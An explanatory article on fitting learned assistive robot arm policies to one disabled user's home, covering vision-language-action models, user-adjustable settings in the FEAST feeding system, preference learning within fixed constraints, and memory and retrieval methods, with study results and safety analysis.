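# Adapting a robot arm's learned behaviour to one disabled user's home after deployment

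## The arm, the learned policy and what differs from home to home

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm with a gripper that reaches, holds and carries for someone whose own arms cannot. It is mounted on a power wheelchair or on a table beside the user. For a long time, the user steered such an arm movement by movement, or engineers programmed it for one job, such as pouring water. Researchers now also run these arms with a learned policy, a function that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into robot movements. The policy's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large number of adjustable values that a developer sets by training on recordings from many places.

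The base policy is the policy as delivered. It is then fitted, in the home, to one kitchen, one body and one person's tastes. This is awkward because, unlike with most factory robots, the person nearest the arm often cannot press a stop button, push the arm away, or guide it by hand through the right movement.

### Who uses an arm, and how they command it

Many users have tetraplegia, a partial or complete loss of movement, including in the arms, that commonly follows a spinal cord injury in the neck. *Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* reports that about 15.4 million people worldwide have a spinal cord injury, and that people with tetraplegia often rank the use of their arms above walking. Other users have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. *User expectations and experiences of an assistive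 robotic arm* covers 14 people with ALS who had a robotic arm on their wheelchair. Ten used it every day and the other four several times a week. More than 70% used it to handle objects, serve drinks, push buttons and make movements close to the body, such as scratching or putting on glasses. Nobody prepared meals with it. All 14 felt safe using it, but the group is small and excludes people who never got a robotic arm.

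Few people have an assistive robot arm. Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living*, blame high cost, complex controls and too little involvement of users in the design. The controls are complex partly because a two-axis joystick supplies only two numbers at a time, while controlling a gripper takes seven: three for position, three for orientation and one for opening and closing. The user therefore has to switch between at least four modes. People who cannot work a joystick by hand may use a chin stick, head switches, eye gaze or speech. *VoiceGuard* (2026), for example, connects speech to a learned policy on a wheelchair-mounted arm.

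Shared autonomy, in which the controller combines the user's input with the robot's own policy, takes over some of this work. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a camera-guided version in a laboratory with twelve users, who did a drinking task and made popcorn. It reduced workload and operating time and improved task success compared with the joystick alone, but some participants did not prefer it, and the two modes scored about the same for usability. In the group's earlier kitchen-task study, *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (2024), participants preferred full joystick control despite its higher mental workload, because it gave them more freedom and a sense of accomplishment.

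### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

A common kind of general policy is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that turns images and a language instruction into robot actions. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) builds on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and lists the main parts: two pretrained image encoders, a language model with 7 billion weights, and a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that combines images, words and the robot's joint readings. For an instruction such as "bring me the mug", one cycle of a typical VLA runs roughly as follows.

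1. The cameras take a picture, and sensors in the arm measure the angle of each joint.
2. The image encoders divide the picture into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers that represents its content. The language model turns the words of the instruction into similar lists.
3. The transformer relates all the lists to one another, which links the word "mug" to the patches that show a mug.
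4. An output stage converts the result into an action chunk, a short run of movements. Each movement is often just seven numbers: a small shift of the gripper in three directions, a small turn about three axes, and how far to open or close.
5. The motors carry out some or all of the chunk, the cameras take a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

Chunk length matters more for feeding than for tidying. If a chunk holds 16 movements and the arm makes ten a second, the last movement is based on an image that is a second and a half old, unless something outside the policy interrupts. That delay is usually harmless when the arm is tidying a worktop, but if the user's head jerks in a spasm during feeding, the fork could end up in the wrong place.

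Some systems make the cycle more responsive. Figure's *Helix*, a VLA for humanoid robots, has a slow part that handles goals and a fast part that issues actions 200 times a second. *Assistron* (2026), a shared-autonomy system for assistive arms, computes the next chunk while the current one is running. It uses flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and changes them in steps until they form a plausible chunk. The user's joystick input guides those steps, so the user can adjust the movement while the VLA keeps it smooth.

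The weights usually come from imitation learning. A person moves the robot through a task, by hand or remotely. A recording of the task done correctly, called a demonstration, pairs each observation *o* (images and joint readings) and instruction *l* with the action *a* that the person chose. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights θ to bring the policy's output π_θ(*o*, *l*) as close as possible to the person's action, by minimising the average of ‖π_θ(*o*, *l*) − *a*‖².

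That formula doesn't measure whether the soup stayed in the spoon or whether the person could reach it. If every demonstrator stopped the spoon a few centimetres from the lips, the policy will too, even for someone who cannot close the gap. Errors can also build up. If the gripper drifts slightly off course, the camera takes a picture that appears in no demonstration, so the policy's next movement is a worse guess and the drift grows. In an unfamiliar kitchen, even the first picture already differs from those in the demonstrations.

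### Place, body and preferences

Three things need fitting, and they go wrong in different ways.

The place itself differs from home to home in its layout, objects and lighting. A feeding arm with a limited workspace fails when the household puts the plate out of reach. In their paper on *FEAST*, a mealtime-assistance system that users can personalise, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) note that earlier feeding robots restrict where the plate and the user can be.

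Users' bodies differ in reach, head movement, spasm and which input devices they can operate. *FEAST* has two disabled co-authors, one of whom has a spinal cord injury in the neck (C4–C6) and can barely move their head. Bite transfer, the movement that brings food to or into the user's mouth, often ends just outside the mouth and relies on the user to lean forward. A policy that relies on this would fail at every bite for this person, however well it picked up the food. The input can also fail. If opening the mouth is the signal for the next bite, ordinary conversation triggers it.

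Preferences include speed, the order of foods, and when the robot should ask before acting. The other disabled co-author, who has multiple sclerosis, wants the arm to retract after each bite at a shared meal because it otherwise blocks the view of the person across the table. Most benchmarks would count delivering the food as a success even if the arm stayed put.

The distinction is useful because the three need different checks. An engineer can test the fit to a kitchen with nobody in the chair. Testing the fit to the user's body requires the user or a very good stand-in, and a mistake can hurt them. Only the user can judge a preference, but getting one wrong is usually just annoying. The three also change at different speeds. Some of the 21 care recipients interviewed by Jenamani and colleagues expected their preferred way of controlling the robot to vary with their energy during the day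 and with their medical condition over longer periods.

In practice, the categories can be hard to tell apart. A user may say "slower, please" out of preference or because they have trouble swallowing. A system that mistakes the swallowing problem for a preference could let a hurried caregiver turn the speed back up.

### How far a general policy gets without fitting

Robots have mostly worked in places they were set up or trained for. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops VLAs, points out that most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where the objects and their positions are known in advance. It adds that even impressive demonstrations often rely on data from the test scene or a very similar one.

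Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported a much harder test in September 2026. Its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of whole-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% without pretraining on human-behaviour data. The company rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its chief executive (Adcock, 2026).

The design isolates the effect of pretraining fairly well, and *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) describes it in detail for the Korean PyTorch community. Figure first trained a network on Index, its dataset of human behaviour, for which contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos by the time of Figure's *Introducing Index*. It then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) for three chores, using data from places other than the 30 homes. Each chore had one fixed policy for all 30 homes. The comparison policies had the same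 architecture and chore data but started from random weights.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
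| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The total without Index works out at 8.3%, which Figure's chart gives as 8% and its text as 9%.

Whole-task scoring is strict. If each of 14 toys were an independent attempt, a 40% chance of getting all of them would mean about a 94% chance per toy. The conversion is rough, because a toy wedged under a sofa is harder to get than one on the rug, but it shows how a good success rate for single movements shrinks over a long task. Figure also counted any trial in which a person had to step in for safety as a failure, which is sensible but assumes that someone is able to step in.

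极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. The robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, and only the homes and objects were new. Still, the gain from 8% to 56% is large, and it came without any training in the test homes. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Helix 2.5 used half as much chore-specific data to match Helix 02, an earlier model trained in the rooms where it would work.

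*A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes the company's hope that humanoids will eventually start useful work in ordinary homes with little or no additional training. If that happens, robots may need much less adapting to each home. They would still need to adapt to the user's body and preferences, because a picture of a kitchen doesn't show that its owner cannot lean forward. The Helix 2.5 tests did not cover personal care, since none of the chores involved touching anyone. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) likewise treats care as a use that needs separate evidence.

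### Five ways to fit the policy, from least change to most

1. Settings. The installer or the user changes the speed, the stopping distance, the order of steps or the moments when the robot asks. The weights stay as they were, which makes this a frozen policy. The change takes minutes and is easy to undo, but it cannot teach the arm a movement it lacks.
2. Memory. The system stores facts and examples from the home, such as which mug belongs to the user, and supplies them to the frozen policy when they are relevant. A wrong entry can do damage, but someone can find it and delete it.
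3. An adapter. Engineers train a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the model frozen. The common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. For a *W* of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million weights, thin matrices of width 16 add only 131,072, or 0.8%. Removing them restores the base policy exactly.
4. Full fine-tuning. Further training may now change every weight in the model. This gives the most room to learn a new movement from demonstrations, and also the most room for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills, and for safety drift, a change in behaviour that was safe before the update.
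5. Trial-and-error learning. The robot varies its own movements, and a score for each outcome decides which variations it keeps. This may alter no more weights than an adapter does. It comes last because the robot will make movements that nobody demonstrated, possibly with the user in reach.

One reason to stay near the top of the list is the amount of data retraining needs. *Assistron* starts from the view that retraining a VLA into an assistive model takes an overwhelming amount of data, and that an assistive system should ideally use the VLA as it is. This is a strong argument against building a new assistive model for every user, but a weaker one against a small adapter that only has to learn one cupboard door. A cautious installer would probably still start with settings and move down the list only when a failure persists, since each step makes it harder to predict what else has changed.

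### An invented case

Some of the later questions require arithmetic based on this invented example. The user has a high spinal-cord injury and cannot move either arm. The robot arm has 20 skills, one of which is bringing food to the mouth. The user eats three meals a day of 30 bites each, so the arm moves towards the user's face 90 times a day, 630 times a week and 32,850 times a year.

At that volume, small error rates matter. If one approach in 100 goes wrong, the user has a bad one nearly every day. At one in 1,000, it happens about every eleven days, and at one in 10,000, about three times a year. If an update made the arm ten times worse, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a trial lunch of 30 bites would still pass without a bad approach about 97 times out of 100.

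## Changing settings and constraints instead of the policy

The least drastic way to adapt an arm to its user is to change its settings and keep the policy frozen. Engineers decide in advance what may change and by how much, and the user chooses within those limits. The drawback is that the user gets only the choices the engineers thought to offer.

FEAST, the Cornell University mealtime system with two disabled co-authors, is adapted by changing settings and constraints. It feeds the user, holds a drink with a straw and brings a wiper to their mouth. It has no single learned policy to freeze, because engineers wrote its skills, which use pretrained networks to find the food and the user's head. Similar settings could be added around a frozen VLA, with some complications.

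### From a request to a changed setting

FEAST stores each skill as a behaviour tree, a readable program that arranges the robot's actions and conditions in a tree. Some nodes of the tree have settings that the user may change. For picking up a bite, Jenamani and colleagues list three:

- speed: low, medium or high
- waiting time before the robot carries on without an answer: 5 to 100 seconds
- asking the user for confirmation: yes or no

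The user may also add a node to a tree, but only one that pauses the arm, waits for a gesture or retracts the arm. The arm may retract only from positions where the team has tested the movement.

A spoken or typed request goes through five steps.

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, receives the request along with a description of the trees, and proposes edits. "Always move as fast as possible" leads to a new speed in several trees.
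2. Ordinary code checks that the edits have the right form and refer to nodes and settings that exist. If they don't, the language model tries again, up to three times.
3. A second check compares each new value with its permitted range, and each new node with the list of three.
4. The system applies the edits that pass and refuses the others.
5. The language model writes a short summary of the outcome for the user.

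The language model never drives the motors. If it misreads a request about a setting, the resulting value is still one the engineers have allowed.

At a dinner with a companion, the co-author with multiple sclerosis asked the arm to "move to retract position after every bite". The language model evidently proposed adding a retraction node for all three tools. Retraction is on the permitted list, and the system added the node for the fork but rejected it for drinks and wipes. No reason appears in the log, but possibly nobody had tested retraction from those positions. The user received a summary of both outcomes.

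An occupational therapist who was trying the system asked for the wiper to come within 3 cm of the face. The setting existed, but 3 cm was outside the permitted range, so the system rejected the edit and explained why. When the therapist asked how close the wiper could come, the system answered 15 cm. But in the co-author's home, the summary of a similar request had given 7 cm for forks, drinks and wipes. Unless the limits differed between the two tests, one of those answers was wrong. The language model writes both the edits and the explanations, and Jenamani and colleagues warn that either can contain fabricated information.

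Both checks test whether a value is allowed, not whether the user wanted it, so they let some wrong edits through. The same co-author wanted to press a button at the end of each sip, and the language model applied the button to the fork and the wiper too. Fixing this took four more requests and two questions. The other co-author wanted fewer confirmation pages, but one request reached the system as "Top show continue confirmation pages", probably because dictation had lost the first letter of "stop", and the system set the robot to ask for confirmation. A current language model would probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4o did, but it would still receive badly dictated requests.

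### What the FEAST tests found

FEAST's design began with video calls in which 21 care recipients watched clips of robot-assisted meals and described what they would need. They made 46 types of request. Jenamani and colleagues count 36 of these as covered by FEAST, 15 by FLAIR (an earlier Cornell feeding system) and 17 by the arm tested outside the laboratory in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025). The comparison somewhat favours FEAST because its own team did the scoring, after designing the system around the same list, and because the two older systems don't offer drinks or wipe mouths.

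The home test took place over five days in January 2025. Each of the two co-authors had a training meal and then three more meals at home: one without distractions, one in front of the television and one in company. According to the per-meal counts, the arm picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it in 70 of 76. Researchers intervened 18 times, 15 of them for hardware or web-page problems, and answered 20 questions. Both users felt more in control and more independent than with their human caregivers. However, they had worked on the system since 2022, so a newcomer would probably find it harder to use.

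The therapist, who was new to the system, sent 13 requests across ten invented scenarios, needed two interventions, and preferred the personalised robot to the default every time. This is useful evidence that a newcomer can operate the system after a short introduction. It is weaker evidence about whether the results suit disabled users, because the therapist was judging on behalf of imagined ones.

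### Learning preferences inside fixed constraints

FEAST waits for the user to ask for a change. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), the robot instead learns preferences from experience, while the engineers' rules stay fixed.

Before a bite, the robot has to choose where to put the plate, how to hold the arm, which sauce to use and what signal to wait for. A plan, *v*, is a full set of these choices. Every plan must satisfy the engineers' constraints, *C*. For example, the plate must not hit the drink, and the arm must be able to reach the food. Usually many plans satisfy *C*, and an ordinary planner takes any of them. The new method adds personal constraints, *C*ₚ, and looks for a plan that satisfies both sets.

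Each personal constraint has an adjustable part that the robot learns. For a blocked view, it is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the most obstruction this user will accept. For sauces, it is a short text about the user's tastes, which a language model uses to evaluate a choice.

At first, the robot knows little about the user. When it has permission to explore, it picks the plan whose reception it is least sure of, as long as the plan satisfies *C*:

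maximise over *v*: (1/|*C*ₚ|) Σ H(*p*ᵢ(*v*)), subject to *c*(*v*) = true for every *c* in *C*

Here *p*ᵢ(*v*) is the estimated probability that plan *v* satisfies personal constraint *i*, and the sum runs over all personal constraints. H is the entropy, H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 when the chances are even.

Take an invented case with three places for the plate and one personal constraint, that the arm must not block the user's view.

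| Plate position | Satisfies *C*? | Chance that the view stays clear | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Yes | 95% | 0.29 |
| Centre | Yes | 50% | 1.00 |
| Right | No, hits the drink | 50% | Not considered |

While exploring, the robot tries the centre position and asks whether the view is blocked. It uses the answer to update its estimate of what this user will accept. When it is only serving a meal, it can use the left position, which it already expects the user to accept. It would learn as much from trying the right position as the centre, but *C* excludes the right position.

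A language model provides the probability for the user's tastes. Silver and colleagues found that such models give yes-or-no answers with far too much confidence, so they ask the model for a rating from 0 to 10 and convert that into a probability.

In one of three kinds of test, a simulation with simulated users, the method learned faster and better than four simpler strategies at cooking, dusting and handing books to a person in bed. A strategy that always acted on its current estimates kept choosing the first book and the first handover position that worked.

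In the web study, 60 people compared the method's choices with non-personalised ones for five imagined meals. They preferred the personalised choices at every meal after the first (p < 0.005). No robot fed anyone in the study, and only 13 of the 60 had ever been fed as an adult.

The robot demonstration had one participant, who answered questions about four meals on the website and ate the fifth with a real arm. The robot moved the plate to keep the view clear. When a drink appeared for the first time, the robot applied the same learned limit to drinking and moved both plate and drink. One answer was therefore useful in a new situation, but this was a single meal, and Silver and colleagues don't report whether the participant was disabled.

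Sometimes no plan satisfies both sets of constraints. When this happened in another cooking simulation, where ingredients were scarce, the robot dropped the personal constraints and planned again. It served every meal but met the user's preferences only 21% of the time. Without that fallback, it nearly always met the preferences but served only 31% of the meals.

Dropping a sauce preference is harmless, but in the book simulation the user's reach was also a personal constraint. The robot learned it by offering books until the user replied, "I can't reach there." A feeding arm that learned how far someone can turn their head in the same way would find the limit only by exceeding it, and might discard the limit when planning became difficult. Physical limits that matter for safety therefore belong in *C*, so somebody has to measure them before the first meal.

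### Ten meals in one home

Whenever the scene changed, FEAST's researchers had to adjust the fixed positions from which the arm looks for the plate and the user. Nanavati and colleagues let the user make these adjustments through a settings menu. It covers three arm positions: above the plate, at rest, and facing the user before the approach. It also covers the arm's distance from the mouth, its speed near the mouth, and the points at which the robot may continue by itself. The user can test a changed position immediately. The menu does not include the force limits or the watchdog, a program that stops the arm if, for example, a sensor disconnects.

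The home test had one user, a co-author with a spinal cord injury at C2, near the top of the neck, who controls a phone or laptop with a mouth joystick. Over five days he fed himself ten meals, alternating daily between his wheelchair and his bed. Researchers set up the robot, cut the food and watched the software. He began every meal by rechecking the settings, because the tilt of the bed or chair, the height of the plate and the light kept changing. An installer therefore can't fit the arm to a home just once.

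He called this amount of control "the sweet spot" because he didn't want to type in code. The planner avoids collisions using a simple model of the user, the furniture and the table, and he could choose between a wheelchair version and a bed version. When the researchers discussed letting him edit the model himself, he told them to automate it. They still concluded that two presets were too few.

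No setting stopped the arm from approaching at eye level, which the user disliked. Face detection also failed in some lighting. Once, a caregiver put a cap on his head to get rid of reflections from his forehead. At other times he bypassed face detection by setting the resting position so that turning a single joint, which he did with one button, would bring the fork to his mouth.

In six of the ten meals, the robot brought at least 80% of bites to the user's mouth by itself, and in five it picked up at least 80% by itself. He found it empowering even though he sometimes had to steer. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from fully dependent at meals to needing only supervision.

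### Is everything inside the limits safe?

If every combination of settings that a user can reach is safe, no request can make the robot dangerous, however badly the language model garbles it. That is an attractive argument, because engineers can make it once, before delivery. But it has a demanding premise. Let Θ₁, …, Θₙ be the permitted ranges, and let *S*_b be the set of complete configurations that are safe for a person with body *b*. The argument needs

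Θ₁ × … × Θₙ ⊆ *S*_b.

FEAST checks only that each new value is within its own range. The rest depends on how well the engineers chose the ranges, and Silver and colleagues say much the same about their own constraints.

The three settings for picking up a bite already allow 3 × 96 × 2 = 576 combinations, counting whole seconds. Engineers could test only the extremes, which works if the danger rises steadily with speed and closeness. But the safe extreme for one person may be the wrong one for another. Jenamani and colleagues interviewed one care recipient who wanted the robot to go as fast as it could until just before it reached their head, and another who has a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe for breathing, and has to eat slowly.

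In four separate scenarios, the therapist got FEAST to accept top speed, a five-second wait, no confirmation page, and an approach that starts without the user opening their mouth. The published checks would not stop a hurried caregiver from combining all four settings for the person with the tracheostomy. FEAST's other protections include collision detection, a fork that breaks away under excessive force, and a stop button for users who can press it, but none of them detects that the user hasn't swallowed yet.

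One remedy is to narrow the ranges for each person before the first meal, ideally with a therapist. Somebody must then decide who may widen them again. In the FEAST home study, the researchers lowered the minimum distance from the mouth from 7 cm to 6 cm during the first dinner because the co-author needed the fork closer. That was probably sensible, but any testing that had justified the 7 cm limit did not cover the new one. A range may also stop fitting the user if their disease progresses.

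The argument doesn't apply to changes that add new code instead of choosing a value from a range. FEAST lets a user record three to five examples of a new gesture and as many of other movements, and the language model uses them to write a small program that detects the gesture. One co-author's detector for a mouth held open for five seconds scored 83%, which with so few recordings means five right out of six. FEAST runs the program in a separate, memory-limited workspace, but a false detection could still bring a fork to someone who isn't ready.

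The one-button shortcut in the other home raises a similar problem. Each part was permitted, and together they moved a fork to a man's mouth without face detection. He did this deliberately and it helped him, but the designers hadn't foreseen it, and the argument holds only if they covered every such combination.

The effect of a setting would be harder to predict with a frozen VLA. Engineers who write a skill know roughly what "medium speed" will do, but a VLA's path depends on the camera image, so the same setting could produce different movements in different kitchens. Pauses, questions and retractions carry over to a VLA fairly easily because they happen between the policy's movements. An adjustment such as "dip deeper" carries over only if the policy accepts depth as an input.

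The home tests are too small to establish how safe the system is. FEAST's six meals included 76 attempts to deliver a bite, fewer than the 90 approaches that the user in the invented case has in one day. Even if none of the 76 caused an injury, the true injury rate could be as high as about one in 25 attempts, at the 95% confidence level. Ranges also don't protect against hardware faults. The arm fell during one of the six meals, possibly because of low voltage, and another fall had cut short a separate meal with the same user.

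The price in flexibility is easier to see. Ten of the 46 request types remain unmet.

| What FEAST lacks | Unmet requests |
|---|---|
| A skill or device | Wiping the mouth of a user who keeps still; noticing that a mouth needs wiping; picking up finger food; keeping food warm |
| A way to give commands | Eye gaze; patterns of button presses |
| A memory | Learning preferences over time; recalling the settings for a familiar scene |
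| A setting open to the user | Changing the arm's fixed positions |
| A style of movement | Moving in a way that looks natural in company |

Most of these gaps come from missing abilities, so looser safety limits wouldn't close them. Nanavati and colleagues' arm already lets users change its fixed positions and switch between preset scenes. The figure of ten therefore overstates how much the safety limits prevent.

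In another way, it understates the limitation, because a request type can count as covered even when a particular request fails. Adjusting the distance from the mouth is covered, but the therapist couldn't set it to 3 cm. One co-author asked for apple slices without ketchup but got the shallowest dip available. The other set the waiting time to 100 seconds at the shared dinner, found that too short for a conversation, and planned to choose a much longer time at the next one, but 100 seconds is the maximum.

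## Remembering the user's objects, habits and examples without retraining

Some details of a home are too specific for a settings menu, such as the user's mug with the chipped rim or the cupboard door that sticks. A robot can store such facts and examples during use and apply them without changing the policy's weights.

Stored information can change the arm's behaviour without retraining because a policy's output depends on its inputs as well as its weights. The action is *a* = π_θ(*o*, *l*, *m*), where θ is the fixed weights, *o* is the observation, *l* is the instruction and *m* is any stored material that the system adds to *o* and *l*.

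| What the system stores | When it uses it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| About five photos of each personal object | At the start of a task | Which object the arm handles |
| 10 to 20 demonstrations of a task | Before each new action chunk | How the arm moves |
| Written notes on people and places | When it plans a request | Which skills run, on what, and in what order |

### Marking the user's own object

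A vision-language-action model (VLA) treats "bring my cup" much as it treats "bring a cup". *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) presents Visual Attentive Prompting (VAP), a five-step method that addresses this problem by colouring in the user's cup on the camera image.

1. Someone takes about five photos of the cup, and an image encoder turns each photo into a list of numbers.
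2. When the user asks for the cup, a detector finds every cup in view, and the encoder turns each of them into a similar list.
3. Each photo votes for the cup it most resembles. If three cups get three votes, one and one, the cup with three wins.
4. A further model outlines the winning cup and follows it from image to image.
5. The system tints the outlined area, say red, and changes "my cup" in the instruction to "the red cup".

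The policy was not trained on this cup, but it can already follow an instruction about a red cup. If the photos are already encoded, finding and outlining the cup takes about 0.25 seconds at the start of a task, and tracking it adds 0.02 seconds to each cycle.

Lee and colleagues tested VAP in a laboratory on a small tabletop arm, with the personal object next to two lookalikes. When the task was only to select the object, success rose from 30%, about what guessing would give, to 80%. When the arm also had to pick the object up and place it, success rose from 18.8% to 58.8%. Describing the object in words helped much less, with at most 45% on selection and about 31% on picking and placing. The team had first fine-tuned the policy for the test setup using other objects, so VAP avoids retraining for each new object, but a new robot or workspace may still require it.

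In 51% of the failures on the real arm, the system marked different objects in the three camera views because it processes each view separately. In the other 49%, the arm failed even though the marking was correct, so better photos wouldn't fix those failures.

Another weakness of the voting rule is that it always picks a winner if any cup is in view. If the user's cup is in the dishwasher, the system tints somebody else's. If the detector finds no cup, the system passes the image on unmarked. An able-bodied user would just swap the cups, but for someone who can't, the robot should probably ask in both cases, and when the cameras disagree.

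### Retrieving demonstrations

If a cupboard door sticks, the system can give the policy examples of the movement needed to open it, because a tint can only direct the arm to the right door.

VLAs trained by imitation don't learn to use such examples. *RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) teaches them to with one extra round of training, which the developer does before delivery. The team recorded 400 demonstrations, 20 for each of 20 simple tasks, and trained the policy to predict each action with four similar moments from other demonstrations in its input. After that, a new task needs only 10 to 20 demonstrations and no further training.

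Before each action chunk, RICL compares the current image from one camera with all the stored ones and retrieves the four nearest moments, along with the actions that the demonstrator took. The policy's output is then blended with the action from the nearest moment:

output = e^(−10*d*) × stored action + (1 − e^(−10*d*)) × policy's prediction

Here *d* is the distance between the two images. The blend applies to the probabilities of the units that encode an action. At *d* = 0 the robot copies the demonstrator. The stored action has a weight of 37% at *d* = 0.1 and less than 1% at *d* = 0.5.

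Sridhar and colleagues tried eight tasks with unfamiliar objects or movements, ten times each, on a laboratory arm. The original policy completed 2.5% of the trials and the RICL policy 31.25%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the original policy on the same demonstrations did about as well, at 31.67%, while fine-tuning the RICL policy on them reached 61.67%. The two fine-tuning figures are consistent with 60 trials rather than 80, so the comparison is rough. With only five demonstrations, the RICL policy began to behave like the original, and once moved an apple instead of the plate it was lying on.

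In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) used 25 simulated tasks to test how much of the gain from retrieval comes from finding the right examples. Retrieval by image gave 40% success, but four moments picked at random still gave 26%, although only about one in 25 of those moments came from the right task. The researchers left out any task that the policy had failed ten times out of ten with image retrieval, so the study provides little evidence about skills the policy lacks.

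More worryingly, they found that 87% of the retrieved moments belonged to the right task when the current image came from an expert's run, but only 52% did when it came from the robot's own run. The arm drifts into positions that no demonstrator visited, and the nearest stored image may then show a different task. An installer who checks retrieval on expert recordings will therefore overestimate its accuracy in use.

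Someone also has to drive the arm through those 10 to 20 demonstrations, and the user often can't. A video of a caregiver doing the task would be much easier to get. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, tried using a video of a person with GPT-Policy, in which GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model, chooses the arm's movements directly. With one video, the robot picked up a towel in two of three attempts and a notebook in two of three. Without the video, it picked up neither. But attempts with the video took 16 to 19 minutes on average, and the robot's two arms repeatedly collided. Adding recorded robot actions to a robot video seemed to help with unscrewing a bottle cap, which succeeded in three of three attempts, compared with two of three using the video alone. For reinserting a plug, the paper's table reports two successes in three attempts, but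 its text reports none.

Larger tests of the same model have given conflicting results on whether examples help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran 340 simulated episodes with and without one example. The success rate was 22.9% without an example, 17.9% with an example made up of images and arm positions, and 12.9% with a text example. One explanation they consider is that the model copied positions from a scene with a different layout. On tasks the model had never completed without an example, it succeeded in 2 of 150 attempts when given the images and arm positions.

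*RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with differently organised examples. Each example shows the scene before a movement, the movement, a record of what the arm carried out, and the scene afterwards. The robot's own recent actions appear in the same format. On three real-robot tasks, the average progress score rose from 14 out of 100 with no demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. The format may well explain the difference, though the tasks and controllers also differed. This approach isn't ready for use near a person, because Zhang and colleagues had to stop their real-robot tests after unsafe actions damaged equipment.

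### Written notes about people and places

Many of a user's preferences change what the robot should do but not how it should move. For example, a vegetarian's request for a sandwich needs a different plan, but the robot picks up the toast the same way.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps facts about users and places in plain text files and leaves the VLA frozen. Each user has a file of habits, preferences, prohibitions and belongings, and a separate file lists the objects in each place. A vision-language model acts as the planner. It receives all the files with every request and divides the request into subtasks for the VLA. For a user whose file contained "diet: vegetarian", a sandwich request produced toast, lettuce, toast. After the user said that they now eat ham, the same request produced toast, ham, lettuce, toast.

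The planner can write to a user's file during a conversation, and a second language model checks the conversation afterwards for anything the planner missed. Both follow a rule to save only lasting facts. In one logged example, a user said that he takes his charger everywhere and that he had to leave by five that day. The system saved the charger habit but not the deadline.

On a real arm in a laboratory, Wang and colleagues counted how many of the planner's subtasks were right:

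| Situation | Correct subtasks |
|---|---|
| Preference from an earlier conversation | 24 of 24 |
| Preference that the user has since revised | 20 of 24 |
| One user's habits on file | 16 of 16 |
| Two users' habits on file | 16 of 18 |
| Ingredient still where the notes place it | 12 of 12 |
| Ingredient moved since | 9 of 12 |

Simple recall was perfect in these small tests, and the errors came when something had changed or when a second person was on file. The counts cover only planning, so a subtask can count as correct even if the arm then drops the lettuce. Counting subtasks also makes errors look rarer than a user would find them, because each sandwich takes three or four subtasks. The 24 subtasks make six to eight sandwiches, and four wrong subtasks could spoil up to four of them.

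Text written by a language model may be wrong, so it shouldn't control the motors. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes PHILIA, a system that keeps preferences, plans and task history in an assistant program. This program can only request capabilities that the robot has advertised, such as observing the scene or running a particular skill. Separate software on the robot generates the movements. Before anything moves, the system checks that the request is authorised, that any required confirmation has arrived, and that the robot is ready. Only one task that moves the robot can run at a time.

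This limits the effect of a bad note, much as FEAST's permitted ranges limit a bad edit. A bad note can still do harm, because a request to serve yoghurt is valid even if the user is allergic to milk. Allergies and swallowing restrictions therefore belong with the fixed constraints, where a language model cannot delete them when it tidies its notes.

### How stored memories go wrong

An outdated note about an object's location is fairly easy to catch, because the robot can check it with its camera. In one CarryOn run, the robot had a note that a carrot was under a lid, but it lifted the lid and found meat. It corrected the note and declined to serve the meat to a vegetarian. Ordinary code rejects the next plan if it doesn't include the correction. Even so, in simulated tests with objects that had moved, the planner both added the new location and removed the old one in only 153 of 176 cases.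 The usual sign of an outdated note is that the robot keeps looking in the old place first.

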